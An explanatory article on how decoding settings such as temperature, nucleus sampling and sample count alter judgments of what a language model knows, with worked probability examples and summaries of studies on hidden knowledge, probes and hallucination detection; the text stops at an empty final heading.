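# How Decoding Settings Change Judgments of What a Language Model Knows

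## From probabilities to an answer: how decoding works

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. A separate procedure, called decoding, selects one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Nearly all chatbots and coding assistants produce their output this way.

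Testers usually see only the finished text. From it they conclude that a model knows a fact or invents one, lies, is holding back on a test, has some ability, or has forgotten something because of training. But the text depends on decoding settings as well as the model, and a different setting can turn a wrong answer into a right one without any change to the model.

### Tokens, logits and temperature

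The fragments are tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and a model's fixed vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any positive or negative number. A function with the name softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one. The conversion includes a setting, the temperature T:

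pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Together, the probabilities form the next-token distribution. At T = 1, this is the distribution that training produced. Lowering T below 1 makes the distribution sharper, and raising it above 1 makes it flatter.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, give an example with four candidate tokens whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The top token's probability rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2, where the last token's probability rises to 0.079. The ranking stays the same throughout. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so T = 0.5 squares the probabilities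 and T = 2 takes their square roots before rescaling. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts this value usually takes the top token instead.

### Picking a token

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up in about a fifth of draws.

Both have known weaknesses. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. A search for high-probability text got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". The researchers blamed the gibberish on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold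 a significant share of the probability. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, estimates that if the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text is almost certain to include at least one token from it.

Two common remedies cut off the tail of unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero, rescales and draws. Because k is fixed, it can't adapt to the number of sensible next words, which is one after "The capital of France is" and hundreds after "The story begins with". Nucleus sampling, or top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set shrinks when the model's distribution is peaked and grows when it is flat. Systems that combine the settings usually apply temperature first and then truncate. Truncation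 matters for testing because it gives the tokens it removes zero probability, so drawing more samples will never produce them, whereas any positive temperature alone leaves every token possible, however unlikely.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting value, the seed. With the same seed, model, input and settings, and the same numerical results from the hardware, sampling gives the same text again. A seed therefore does not make a model better or worse; it fixes which of the possible outputs the tester happens to get. (Greedy decoding needs no seed, although deployed services can vary even at temperature zero.)

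A tester also chooses how many outputs to draw for each question (the sample count) and whether to average their accuracy, check whether any is right, or take a vote. These choices, together with temperature and truncation, make up the decoding protocol.

### One question, many scores

Suppose a model answers a question in two tokens, and only one answer is right. The first token is A with probability 0.40, B with probability 0.35, or C with probability 0.25. After A, the model gives one of two wrong answers, each with probability 0.5. After B, it gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.1. After C, it always gives the same wrong answer. The four wrong answers are all different.

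Multiplying along each branch gives the probability of every complete output:

| Output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, then wrong answer 1 | 0.40 × 0.5 | 0.200 |
| A, then wrong answer 2 | 0.40 × 0.5 | 0.200 |
| **B, then the right answer** | 0.35 × 0.9 | **0.315** |
| B, then wrong answer 3 | 0.35 × 0.1 | 0.035 |
| C, then wrong answer 4 | 0.25 × 1 | 0.250 |

The right answer is the most probable complete output. Greedy decoding never finds it because it chooses A at the first step, and every continuation of A is wrong. A tester who uses greedy decoding will record a failure however many times they run the question.

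One sample at T = 1 is right 31.5% of the time. At T = 0.5, the first-token probabilities become 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625 before rescaling, which gives B a share of 0.355. After B, the probability of the right continuation rises from 0.9 to 0.988, so a sample is right about 35% of the time. With top-p at 0.7 and T = 1, A and B together reach 0.75, so C drops out and B's share becomes 0.35 / 0.75, or 0.467. After B, the right continuation alone exceeds 0.7, so the wrong one drops out too and a sample is right about 47% of the time. At p = 0.3, only A would remain as a first token, and the score would be zero.

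With ten samples at T = 1, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.685¹⁰, about 2%, so the right answer turns up at least once about 98% of the time. Researchers report this score as pass@k, here with k = 10. Voting, which picks the most frequent answer, also works well over many samples, because the right answer appears more often than any single wrong answer, even though it appears in under a third of samples.

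| Decoding protocol | Chance of scoring as right |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% |
| One sample, T = 0.1 | 21% |
| One sample, T = 0.5 | 35% |
| One sample, T = 1 | 31.5% |
| One sample, T = 2 | 26% |
| One sample, T = 1, top-p 0.7 | 47% |
| Ten samples, T = 1, any one right | 98% |
| Majority vote over many samples, T = 1 | close to 100% |

### Why cooling can help and then hurt

As the temperature drops from 2, the single-sample score rises to about 35% and then falls to zero. Accuracy can therefore peak at an intermediate temperature, so a tester who sees no difference between two temperatures may have picked one on each side of the peak.

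*Control the Temperature* (2025) defines a quantity, *sampling risk*, that helps explain the shape. At any point in a text, it is the accuracy of finishing greedily from there minus the average accuracy of sampling just the next token and finishing greedily after that. At the start of the example, greedy decoding scores 0, while a sampled first token is B 35% of the time and then leads to the right answer, so the risk is −0.35 and randomness helps. Once B is in place, greedy decoding scores 1 and sampling the next token scores 0.9 on average, so the risk is +0.10 and randomness hurts, but the same temperature has to be used at both positions.

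The example also shows that choosing the most probable token at each step may not lead to the most probable answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that lowering the temperature is not the same as favouring the more probable complete outputs. Low-temperature sampling in effect adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token, then raises the total to a power. Sharpening whole outputs means raising each output's probability to the power before adding. Compared with this, low-temperature sampling favours tokens like A, which have several middling continuations, over tokens like B, which have one strong continuation. In the example, squaring the probabilities of whole outputs gives the right answer a probability of about 41%, against 35% for squaring token by token. As the power increases, the right answer's probability approaches 100% under the first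 method and zero under the second.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, use a similar toy problem, in which a model asked for 2 + 2 either plans (0.4) or guesses (0.6). At T = 0.25 it guesses 83.5% of the time. A guess is right with probability 0.55, so greedy decoding would choose to guess and still get the sum right. A low temperature can therefore hide the fact that a model uses a poor method, just as it can hide a good answer the model could have given.

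Looking for the most probable output works in the three-branch example because of the numbers used there, but testers should not assume it works in general. Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested this in *When are likely answers right?*, using eight decoding methods and six benchmarks on open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. Across questions in the same dataset, more probable outputs were often more likely to be correct, most clearly in mathematics. But changing a decoding setting to get more probable outputs lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. Among repeated answers to the same question, probability and correctness were on average unrelated, except on the mathematics set. In line with this, a plain majority vote mostly did better than one that gave extra weight to probable answers.

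An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of stating it. If A's two continuations were two wordings of the same wrong answer, that answer would have a total probability of 0.40 and would win the vote, although the right answer would still be the most probable single string.

### How much this matters in real models

In real models, too, changing the decoding settings can raise or lower scores. Ji and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with sampling at T = 0.25 on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The lower temperature raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a model without further training on the task, from 49.8% to 62.8%, and a majority vote over 16 samples raised it to 67.0%. For DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been tuned for mathematics with reinforcement learning, the lower temperature reduced the score from 49.2% to 41.2%, while voting gave 49.2%,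 the same as ordinary sampling. Ji and colleagues suggest that the training had already sharpened the model's distribution, which explains the lack of a gain better than it explains the eight-point loss.

In other tests temperature does almost nothing. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave three models 240 arithmetic and variable-tracking problems and asked for only the final number. Mixtral-8x7B scored between 30.1% and 30.4% at every setting from greedy to T = 1, and Qwen2.5-3B between 11.5% and 12.1%. Both had had instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The one model without it, OLMoE-7B, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. These models are small by current standards, and the very short outputs gave temperature few chances to change the answer. Still, the result is a useful check on the worked example, whose three branches describe questions on which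 the model's probabilities are spread out. When one continuation is far more likely than the others at every step, all reasonable protocols will agree.

### When a chain of thought comes first

The strongest models no longer typically produce short outputs. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and the tester may see only part of it or none. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this hidden text is a token sequence like any other. The variation can come simply from sampling over a longer run of tokens; the network does not explore random paths internally. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has no separate reasoning stage, averaged about 640 tokens per solution on MATH500 in one of Ji and colleagues' comparisons, and a reasoning model can write many thousands. A temperature or top-p setting can therefore be applied thousands of times before the tester sees the first word of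 the answer.

Small effects can build up over that distance. An early choice of method can certainly settle the result, though Aboulalaâ's claim that a single implausible token derails everything after it is too pessimistic for models whose chains of thought often include checks and corrections. By the time the model reaches its answer, most of the uncertainty may be gone. In the worked example, the right continuation has probability 0.9 after B, which looks like confidence, but its probability at the outset was 0.315. Another run of the same model might have reached wrong answer 4 with just as much apparent confidence.

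Testers also cannot read the answer's probability directly off the model. They would have to add up the probabilities of every chain of thought that ends in the answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are already about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of only 20 tokens. They can estimate the probability only by drawing samples under some protocol.

Many reasoning models also have a reasoning effort setting, which is easy to mistake for a decoding setting. OpenAI describes its version as guidance on how much the model should think, with values that depend on the model and can range from "none" to "max". Effort affects how much reasoning the model generates before its answer. The answer then follows different text, so the model computes different probabilities for it. Temperature doesn't change the logits for a given text, only how the decoder samples from them. Either setting can change a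 test score, so a report that gives only one is incomplete.

A teaching text, *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), states that temperature "does not change what the model knows". This is clearly right in one sense, since temperature doesn't change the weights or the logits for a given text. But with both fixed, the three-branch model's share of correct answers is zero, a third, nearly half or almost all, depending on the protocol. It is therefore unclear which of these results someone means when they say that the model knows the answer, or that it does not.

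## Knowing a fact: four things the word can mean

Researchers use at least four tests for whether a model knows a fact, and the tests disagree on questions like the three-branch one.

### Four readings of "knows"

- On the greedy reading, a model knows the answer if greedy decoding produces it.
- On the frequency reading, it knows the answer if a single sample is right with a probability above some threshold.
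- On the at-least-once reading, it knows the answer if at least one of k samples is right. Researchers use this reading to argue that a model can solve a hard reasoning problem, or that it has kept a supposedly unlearned fact.
- On the ranking reading, it knows the answer if some score computed from the model puts right answers above wrong ones. The score may be the probability of the whole answer, and the tester does not need to generate anything.

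The table below applies each reading to that example. On the frequency reading, whether the model counts as knowing the fact depends on the threshold. Changing the temperature or truncation cannot raise the score above one half, because A always keeps a larger share than B.

| Reading | Result on the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Wrong answer | Does not know |
| Frequency, T = 1, threshold 0.5 | Right 31.5% of the time | Does not know |
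| Frequency, T = 1, threshold 0.25 | Right 31.5% of the time | Knows |
| At least once, ten samples, T = 1 | 98% chance of a right answer | Almost certainly knows |
| Ranking by output probability, T = 1 | Beats four of four wrong answers | Knows |
| Ranking by output probability, T = 0.1 | Beats two of four wrong answers | Knows in part |

The last row shows that even ranking can depend on temperature. If the tester computes the score from probabilities at T = 0.1, the two wrong answers after A get about 39% each and the right answer gets 21%. Researchers normally use the model's unscaled probabilities, which is the same as choosing T = 1.

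The greedy reading is not always the strictest of the four. If the right answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, greedy decoding gives the right answer every time, but 70% of samples at T = 1 are wrong.

### The argument from a wrong greedy answer

Many tests record one greedy answer per question and count a wrong one as missing knowledge. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

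1. The greedy answer is wrong.
2. The greedy answer is the model's best guess.
3. If the model knew the answer, its best guess would be right.

It follows that the model does not know the answer. The logic is valid, so everything depends on the premises.

Whether an answer is marked wrong depends partly on the grader. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a study of factual knowledge in three open models, compared two grading methods against human labels. Exact string matching recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question, because the models often worded them differently from the answer key. A second language model acting as judge recognised practically all the correct answers, and 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were correct.

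The three-branch example shows that the greedy answer is not always the model's best guess, if "best" means most probable. For short factual answers, the difference in accuracy is usually small. In *Inside-Out*, greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.3% for the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers and 22.0% for the most frequent. "Best" could also mean the answer that the model rates highest when a tester asks it to check several candidates, which can differ from the answer it generates.

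The third premise is the weakest. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts false answers by whether the model knew the correct one. The study took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and changed the text that came before them. The models then got 4% to 14% of the questions wrong, depending on the model, the dataset and the added text. For example, Llama-3.1-8B first gave the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but with an added instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it gave the arctic fox.

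A defender of the premise could say that the model knew the answer under the first prompt but not under the second. This is consistent, but it makes knowledge a property of a model and a prompt together, so a single wrong answer no longer supports a general claim about the model. The defender could instead define knowing as giving the right greedy answer. The premise is then true by definition, and the conclusion means only that the greedy answer was wrong.

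*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* takes the opposite view, that temperature has no bearing on what a model knows. This is a good reason not to infer ignorance from one greedy answer. But an answer cannot count as known just because the model could produce it, since every string has some probability and the model would then know the answer to every question. If the answer has to be probable enough to turn up in practice, the tester must specify how many samples to draw and at what temperature, so the definition again depends on decoding settings. The view also depends on the assumption that knowledge shows up in the output distribution at all, which *Inside-Out* questions.

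### Knowledge as ranking: the *Inside-Out* experiment

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by pairs of answers. For a question q, they take every pair made of one right answer a and one plausible wrong answer b, and call the set of pairs Ω. Given a score S, the model's knowledge of the answer is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

K(q; S) = (1 / |Ω|) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)]

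The sum runs over all pairs in Ω, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. Different wordings of the right answer count separately, so a model should rank both "NYC" and "New York City" above "Paris". The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, although the experiment used only one wording per question. If K = 1, the researchers say the model knows the fact perfectly.

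They call a score external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and they tested three of these:

- the probability of the whole answer, P(a | q);
- the same probability adjusted for length, by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens;
- P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer correct when a prompt asks it to check.

An internal score can also use the model's intermediate computations. The study's internal score came from a probe, a small linear classifier that uses the model's activations for a question and a candidate answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The study defines a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

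Their question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" shows how the scores can differ. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Two right and four wrong candidates make eight right-wrong pairs. P(a | q) ordered three of them correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight. But the probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability of 0.465, so a yes-or-no cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected that right answer.

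The main experiment used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B and about 1,700 questions asking who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represents a musician. For each question, the researchers generated one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at T = 1. The correct answer from the dataset was missing from these for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it.

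The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and every subject. The average relative gap was 40%, which would be the gap between a K of 0.70 and a K of 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so these models were better at recognising a right answer than at producing one.

The same experiment shows how much the choice of reading matters on real questions. These are averages over the three models:

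| Measurement | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| An answer picked at random from the samples is right | 13.3% |
| The greedy answer is right | 21.2% |
| The probe's top-ranked answer is right, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| At least one of 1,000 samples is right | 44.3% |

Depending on the row, the models know about an eighth of the answers or nearly half. The last two rows also count different sets of questions as known. The models often produced a right answer that the probe failed to rank first. Conversely, in 9% of questions the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though that answer had not appeared in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which required that no wording of the right answer had appeared and that the model gave the dataset's wording a probability below 0.01.

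The 9% figure depends on the decoding protocol. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples, but almost no chance of being absent from 10,000. Some of these answers might therefore appear if the tester drew more samples or raised the temperature. The probe also only had to score the correct answer above the wrong answers the model had produced, not above every possible wrong answer. Still, the result shows that an answer can be absent from 1,000 samples even when a probe of the model's activations scores it above every answer the model did produce.

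### Does the probe find knowledge or add it?

One objection is that the probe may learn facts, or ways of guessing them, from its labelled training examples. Its success would then be weak evidence of what the model knows.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, since knowing one spouse reveals the other. Halving the training set made little difference, which would be surprising if the probe worked by memorising facts. The probe is also a linear classifier, with little room to store facts about people and products that were not in its training data.

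For each training pair, they took a correct greedy answer and sampled a wrong answer to the same question at T = 2. If the probe had learned from right answers to easy questions and wrong answers to hard ones, it might only have learned to tell easy questions from hard ones. This method treats a correct greedy answer as a sign of knowledge, which is much safer than treating a wrong one as a sign of ignorance.

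Greedy answers are usually more probable than answers sampled at T = 2, so the probe could have learned from these pairs to recognise probable answers. But a probe that had learned only this would have put the never-sampled answers near the bottom, and could not have produced the 9% result.

The probe may have learned general patterns, such as which kinds of names go with which kinds of record label, and this is harder to rule out. *Inside-Out* compares the probe with the model's own probabilities, but not with a classifier that sees only the text of the question and answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) made a similar comparison in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, using models that wrote out conclusions to logical arguments. A simple predictor using ten visible features, such as the length and format of the answer, did at least as well as probes. Those models often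 failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The short names in *Inside-Out* reveal less about whether an answer is correct, but the comparison would still be worth making.

The probe might instead pick up what makes an answer likely to be right in general, rather than anything specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026), which investigates whether models have privileged knowledge of their own correctness, describes earlier work in which a predictor trained on past answers from several models performed about as well as probes made for a single model.

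Villuri and colleagues also argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output logits. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the model answered yes to all 1,200, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet when one valid and one invalid conclusion were compared, the margin by which the logit for "yes" exceeded the logit for "no" was larger for the valid one about 89% of the time. A probe ranked such pairs correctly 96% of the time.

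Every margin was above zero, so greedy decoding, which answers yes whenever the margin is positive, always answered yes. Moving the cut-off from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy to 81% without access to the model's internal activations. Sampling would have been a poor substitute, since a model choosing between the two words at T = 1 would still answer yes about 95% of the time at a margin of 2.9. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.8 percentage points.

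This is a strong objection to any study that compares a probe only with a model's written answers. It is less damaging to *Inside-Out*, which also judged the external scores by how they ranked the candidates. Adding a constant to every candidate's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so a misplaced cut-off cannot explain the 40% gap. The two studies also test different things: the logic problems contain all the information needed to solve them, whereas the model has to recall who married whom. Probes may add more when the task is recall. However, *Inside-Out* tried only three external scores, none of them trained, while its definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score. A better one could shrink the gap.

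### Sorting questions into known and unknown

Most researchers who need to measure what a model knows use a simpler method than a probe. Simhi and colleagues, for example, generate one greedy answer and five samples at T = 0.5 for each question. They class the question as known if all six answers match the answer key exactly and as unknown if none does. They put the remaining questions in a middle range and leave them out of the later analysis. A known question must therefore satisfy both the greedy reading and a strict frequency reading. A single match is enough to keep a question out of the unknown class, which is the at-least-once reading with a small k.

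They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 65% to 67% of the answers counted as known, depending on the model, and 29% to 32% as unknown. On Natural Questions, which is harder, 31% to 35% counted as known and 60% to 64% as unknown. The middle range never held more than about 5%.

Two made-up questions show how the settings could change these classes. Each has four possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 at T = 1. The right answer has a probability of 0.60 in question X and 0.20 in question Y. The greedy answer is therefore always right for X and always wrong for Y, and only the sampled answers vary.

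| Samples drawn in addition to the greedy answer | Chance that X counts as known | Chance that Y counts as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Five at T = 0.2 | 97% | 98% |
| Five at T = 0.5 | 44% | 61% |
| Ten at T = 0.5 | 19% | 37% |
| Five at T = 1 | 8% | 33% |
| Ten at T = 1 | 1% | 11% |

At T = 0.5, for example, squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives X's right answer a probability of 0.847, so the chance that all five samples are right is 0.847⁵, or 0.44. When the samples are not unanimous, X and Y fall into the middle range. A tester who lowers the temperature will find fewer questions in that range, even though the model is the same. Drawing more samples puts more questions there, because each extra sample could break a unanimous result.

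The sorting was much less sensitive to the configuration on real questions. Simhi and colleagues repeated it on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with eight configurations, which varied the temperature (0.5, 1 and 1.5), the number of samples (five or ten), the answer length and the examples in the prompt. On average, two configurations agreed on 92% to 94% of questions, depending on the model. Removing the examples from the prompt caused the most disagreement, lowering agreement to about 80%. That configuration is in seven of the 28 pairs, so the other 21 pairs must have agreed on roughly 96% to 98% of questions on average.

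For short trivia answers with examples in the prompt, temperature hardly affects which questions count as known. Questions like X and Y are rare in this dataset. The study supports the label "unknown" less strongly, because six or eleven failures cannot rule out an answer that would appear once in a few hundred samples.

Simhi and colleagues checked their classes by steering, adding a vector to the model's activations to push it towards truthful answers. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of wrong answers to known questions and only 5% to 7% of wrong answers to unknown ones, which suggests that the classes reflect something real in the model. The corrected answers to unknown questions may be lucky guesses, or they may be facts that the model had failed to produce in six attempts.

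### Luck and robustness

Philosophers have long asked what knowledge requires beyond a right answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro and colleagues, 2024) connects the question of what language models know with epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. It cites Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, which describes people who have good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. In a standard example of the same kind, someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Most philosophers agree that this person does not know the time.

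Lucky guesses are a particular problem for the at-least-once reading. Suppose a model knows nothing about a country except that its capital must be one of about 200 cities, and picks one at random each time. It has a 5% chance of naming the right one within ten samples and a 99% chance within 1,000. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues left out capitals and other answers that are easy to guess. A spouse's name is much harder to guess by chance, so a single right answer among many samples is better evidence that the model knows it.

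One way to exclude luck is to require right answers to several versions of a question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) do this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which tests 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight answers per question at T = 1. Each fact has four questions, two differently worded ones for each half of the fact. To count as knowing the fact, a model must get more than half of its gradable answers right on every one of the four. The paper separately calls a fact encoded if the model passes either of two easier tasks, which supply the passage leading up to the fact.

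The best models Calderon and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but still failed to recall 26% to 34% without a chain of thought. In response to work like *Inside-Out*, they suggest that a fact that looks hidden may be one the model can recall only in the right context. The *Inside-Out* experiment doesn't rule this out, since it used a single prompt for each model, and *Inside-Out* acknowledges that a better prompt might have improved the answers.

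However, part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass at least one of two tasks 98% of the time, but all four of the others only 52% of the time. With only eight samples, a borderline model can also fail by chance. A model that is right 60% of the time on each of the four questions is above the threshold on all of them, but it would pass all four tests only about 12% of the time.

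The gap between encoding a fact and directly recalling it is much wider for obscure facts, which the definitions alone do not explain. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It could directly recall 63% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 85% of those from the most visited.

Letting a model reason first can also bring out facts that direct answers miss. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that can answer with or without a chain of thought, drawing up to 100 samples per question. Reasoning raised the chance of at least one right answer for every model on both sets of factual questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Most of the questions needed no step-by-step deduction.

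One experiment replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This text contained no information about the question, yet single-answer accuracy was higher than when the model answered directly, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one question set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the models recalled related facts before answering. If an answer is missing from 100 direct samples, the same model may still be able to produce it after generating other text. A tester who reports that a model does not know a fact should therefore say whether it was allowed to reason first.

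## Hallucination and confidence: one wrong answer or a pattern of answers

A model hallucinates when it gives a false answer as if it were true. Testers often judge this from one output per question, but a single false output can come from three different situations. The model may give the same false answer almost every time, which looks like a stable false belief. It may have no settled answer and guess something different on each run. Or it may usually be right, and the tester saw a rare mistake. Testers need repeated answers to tell these cases apart. The remedies also differ, because a majority vote removes a rare mistake but makes a stable error look more certain.

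### Sorting errors by resampling

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at T = 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, which is correct, once. When asked who wrote the novel *The Kill List*, it gave more than 20 different names, and the correct one, Frederick Forsyth, appeared once. When asked which letter appears in no US state's name, it answered Q, which is correct, half the time and X the other half.

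| Pattern | Rule for 30 answers |
|---|---|
| Consistently correct | The right answer appears in at least half |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer appears in at least half |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, with counts no more than five apart |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers appear |
| Refusal | The model declines in at least half |

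These patterns covered 96% of the model's errors on TriviaQA. An unlucky draw is a wrong output on a consistently correct question.

Thirty samples sort questions only roughly. A wrong answer with a true probability of 50% will appear at least the 15 times needed for "consistently incorrect" about 57% of the time. A right answer with a true probability of 2% will be missing from all 30 samples about 55% of the time, so "never right" and "right once" often describe the same kind of question.

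The sorting also depends on temperature. Suppose a question has 17 possible one-token answers. At T = 1, one wrong answer has probability 0.20 and the other 16, including the right one, have 0.05 each. Thirty samples will typically contain about 14 different answers, so the model appears to be guessing. At T = 0.25, the most likely answer's probability rises to 0.94. The same model then gives that wrong answer about 28 times out of 30, and a tester would record a stable false belief.

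### Choosing one answer from thirty

Orgad and colleagues also compared four ways of settling on an answer: greedy decoding, a random pick from the 30 samples, a majority vote among them, and a probe that chose the sample it rated most likely to be correct. These are the shares of right answers for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA:

| Questions | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
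| All | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly correct, with some errors | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Two competing answers | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| Many answers, at least one right | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| Mostly one wrong answer, at least one right | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |

The last row contains a zero by definition, because the most frequent answer to those questions is wrong. The greedy column shows that greedy decoding still failed 12% of the time on questions the model mostly got right when sampled. A greedy error can therefore be an isolated mistake, even though greedy decoding involves no randomness.

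The probe's success on the last three rows was early evidence for hidden knowledge, which *Inside-Out* defined and measured the following year. But the probe had no advantage on TriviaQA as a whole for the base version of Mistral-7B, which had no instruction tuning. It scored 62%, against 63% for greedy decoding and 65% for the vote. Later work by Villuri and colleagues on output logits has raised the question of how much of a probe's advantage depends on access to the activations.

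Orgad and colleagues then tried to predict the error type from the activations behind a single greedy answer. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a question of the given type receives a higher score than a question of another type, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Across four models, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for "many answers" but only 0.59 to 0.67 for "consistently incorrect", so guessing was much easier to detect from one run than a stable error was.

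### From samples to an uncertainty score

Many hallucination detectors skip the categories and reduce the samples to one number. The best-known is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a version with these steps:

1. Generate one answer at temperature zero and grade it as right or wrong.
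2. Sample a set of answers to the same question at a high temperature.
3. Group the answers that mean the same. This version turns each answer into a vector and groups those with a similarity above 0.75.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group k to get P(Cₖ).
5. Compute the entropy, H = −Σₖ P(Cₖ) log P(Cₖ).
6. Check whether the wrong answers from step 1 tend to come with higher entropy.

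If every answer has the same meaning, H is zero. It grows as the probability spreads over more meanings.

Other studies use the same name for different calculations. Some count the answers in each group instead of adding their probabilities. Others take an unweighted average of −log P(Cₖ) over the groups. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted formula gives 0.33 and the unweighted one 1.20, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

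Temperature affects which answers are sampled in step 2 and can also change the probabilities in step 4, as the formulas in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) show. A tester who samples at one temperature and computes the probabilities at another should report both.

The table below shows both effects on the 17-answer question and on a second made-up question. For the second question, the right answer has probability 0.80 at T = 1, and each of the four wrong answers has probability 0.05.

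| Temperature | Entropy, guessed question | Entropy, mostly right question | Chance that ten samples of the guessed question all give the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.78 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 2.81 | 1.39 | almost 0% |

A tester who treats an entropy above 1 as uncertain will judge the model certain on both questions at T = 0.25 and uncertain on both at T = 2. The guessed question has the higher entropy in every row, so a tester who only ranks questions by uncertainty could use any of these temperatures, given enough samples. With only ten samples at T = 0.25, though, the answers to the guessed question will usually all be the same.

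The number of samples also changes the score, because a small sample misses rare meanings. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured this with GPT-4o on 175 programming problems at T = 1. Average semantic entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30, then grew much more slowly. A cut-off chosen for five samples would flag far more problems if applied to 30.

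### When variety is not ignorance

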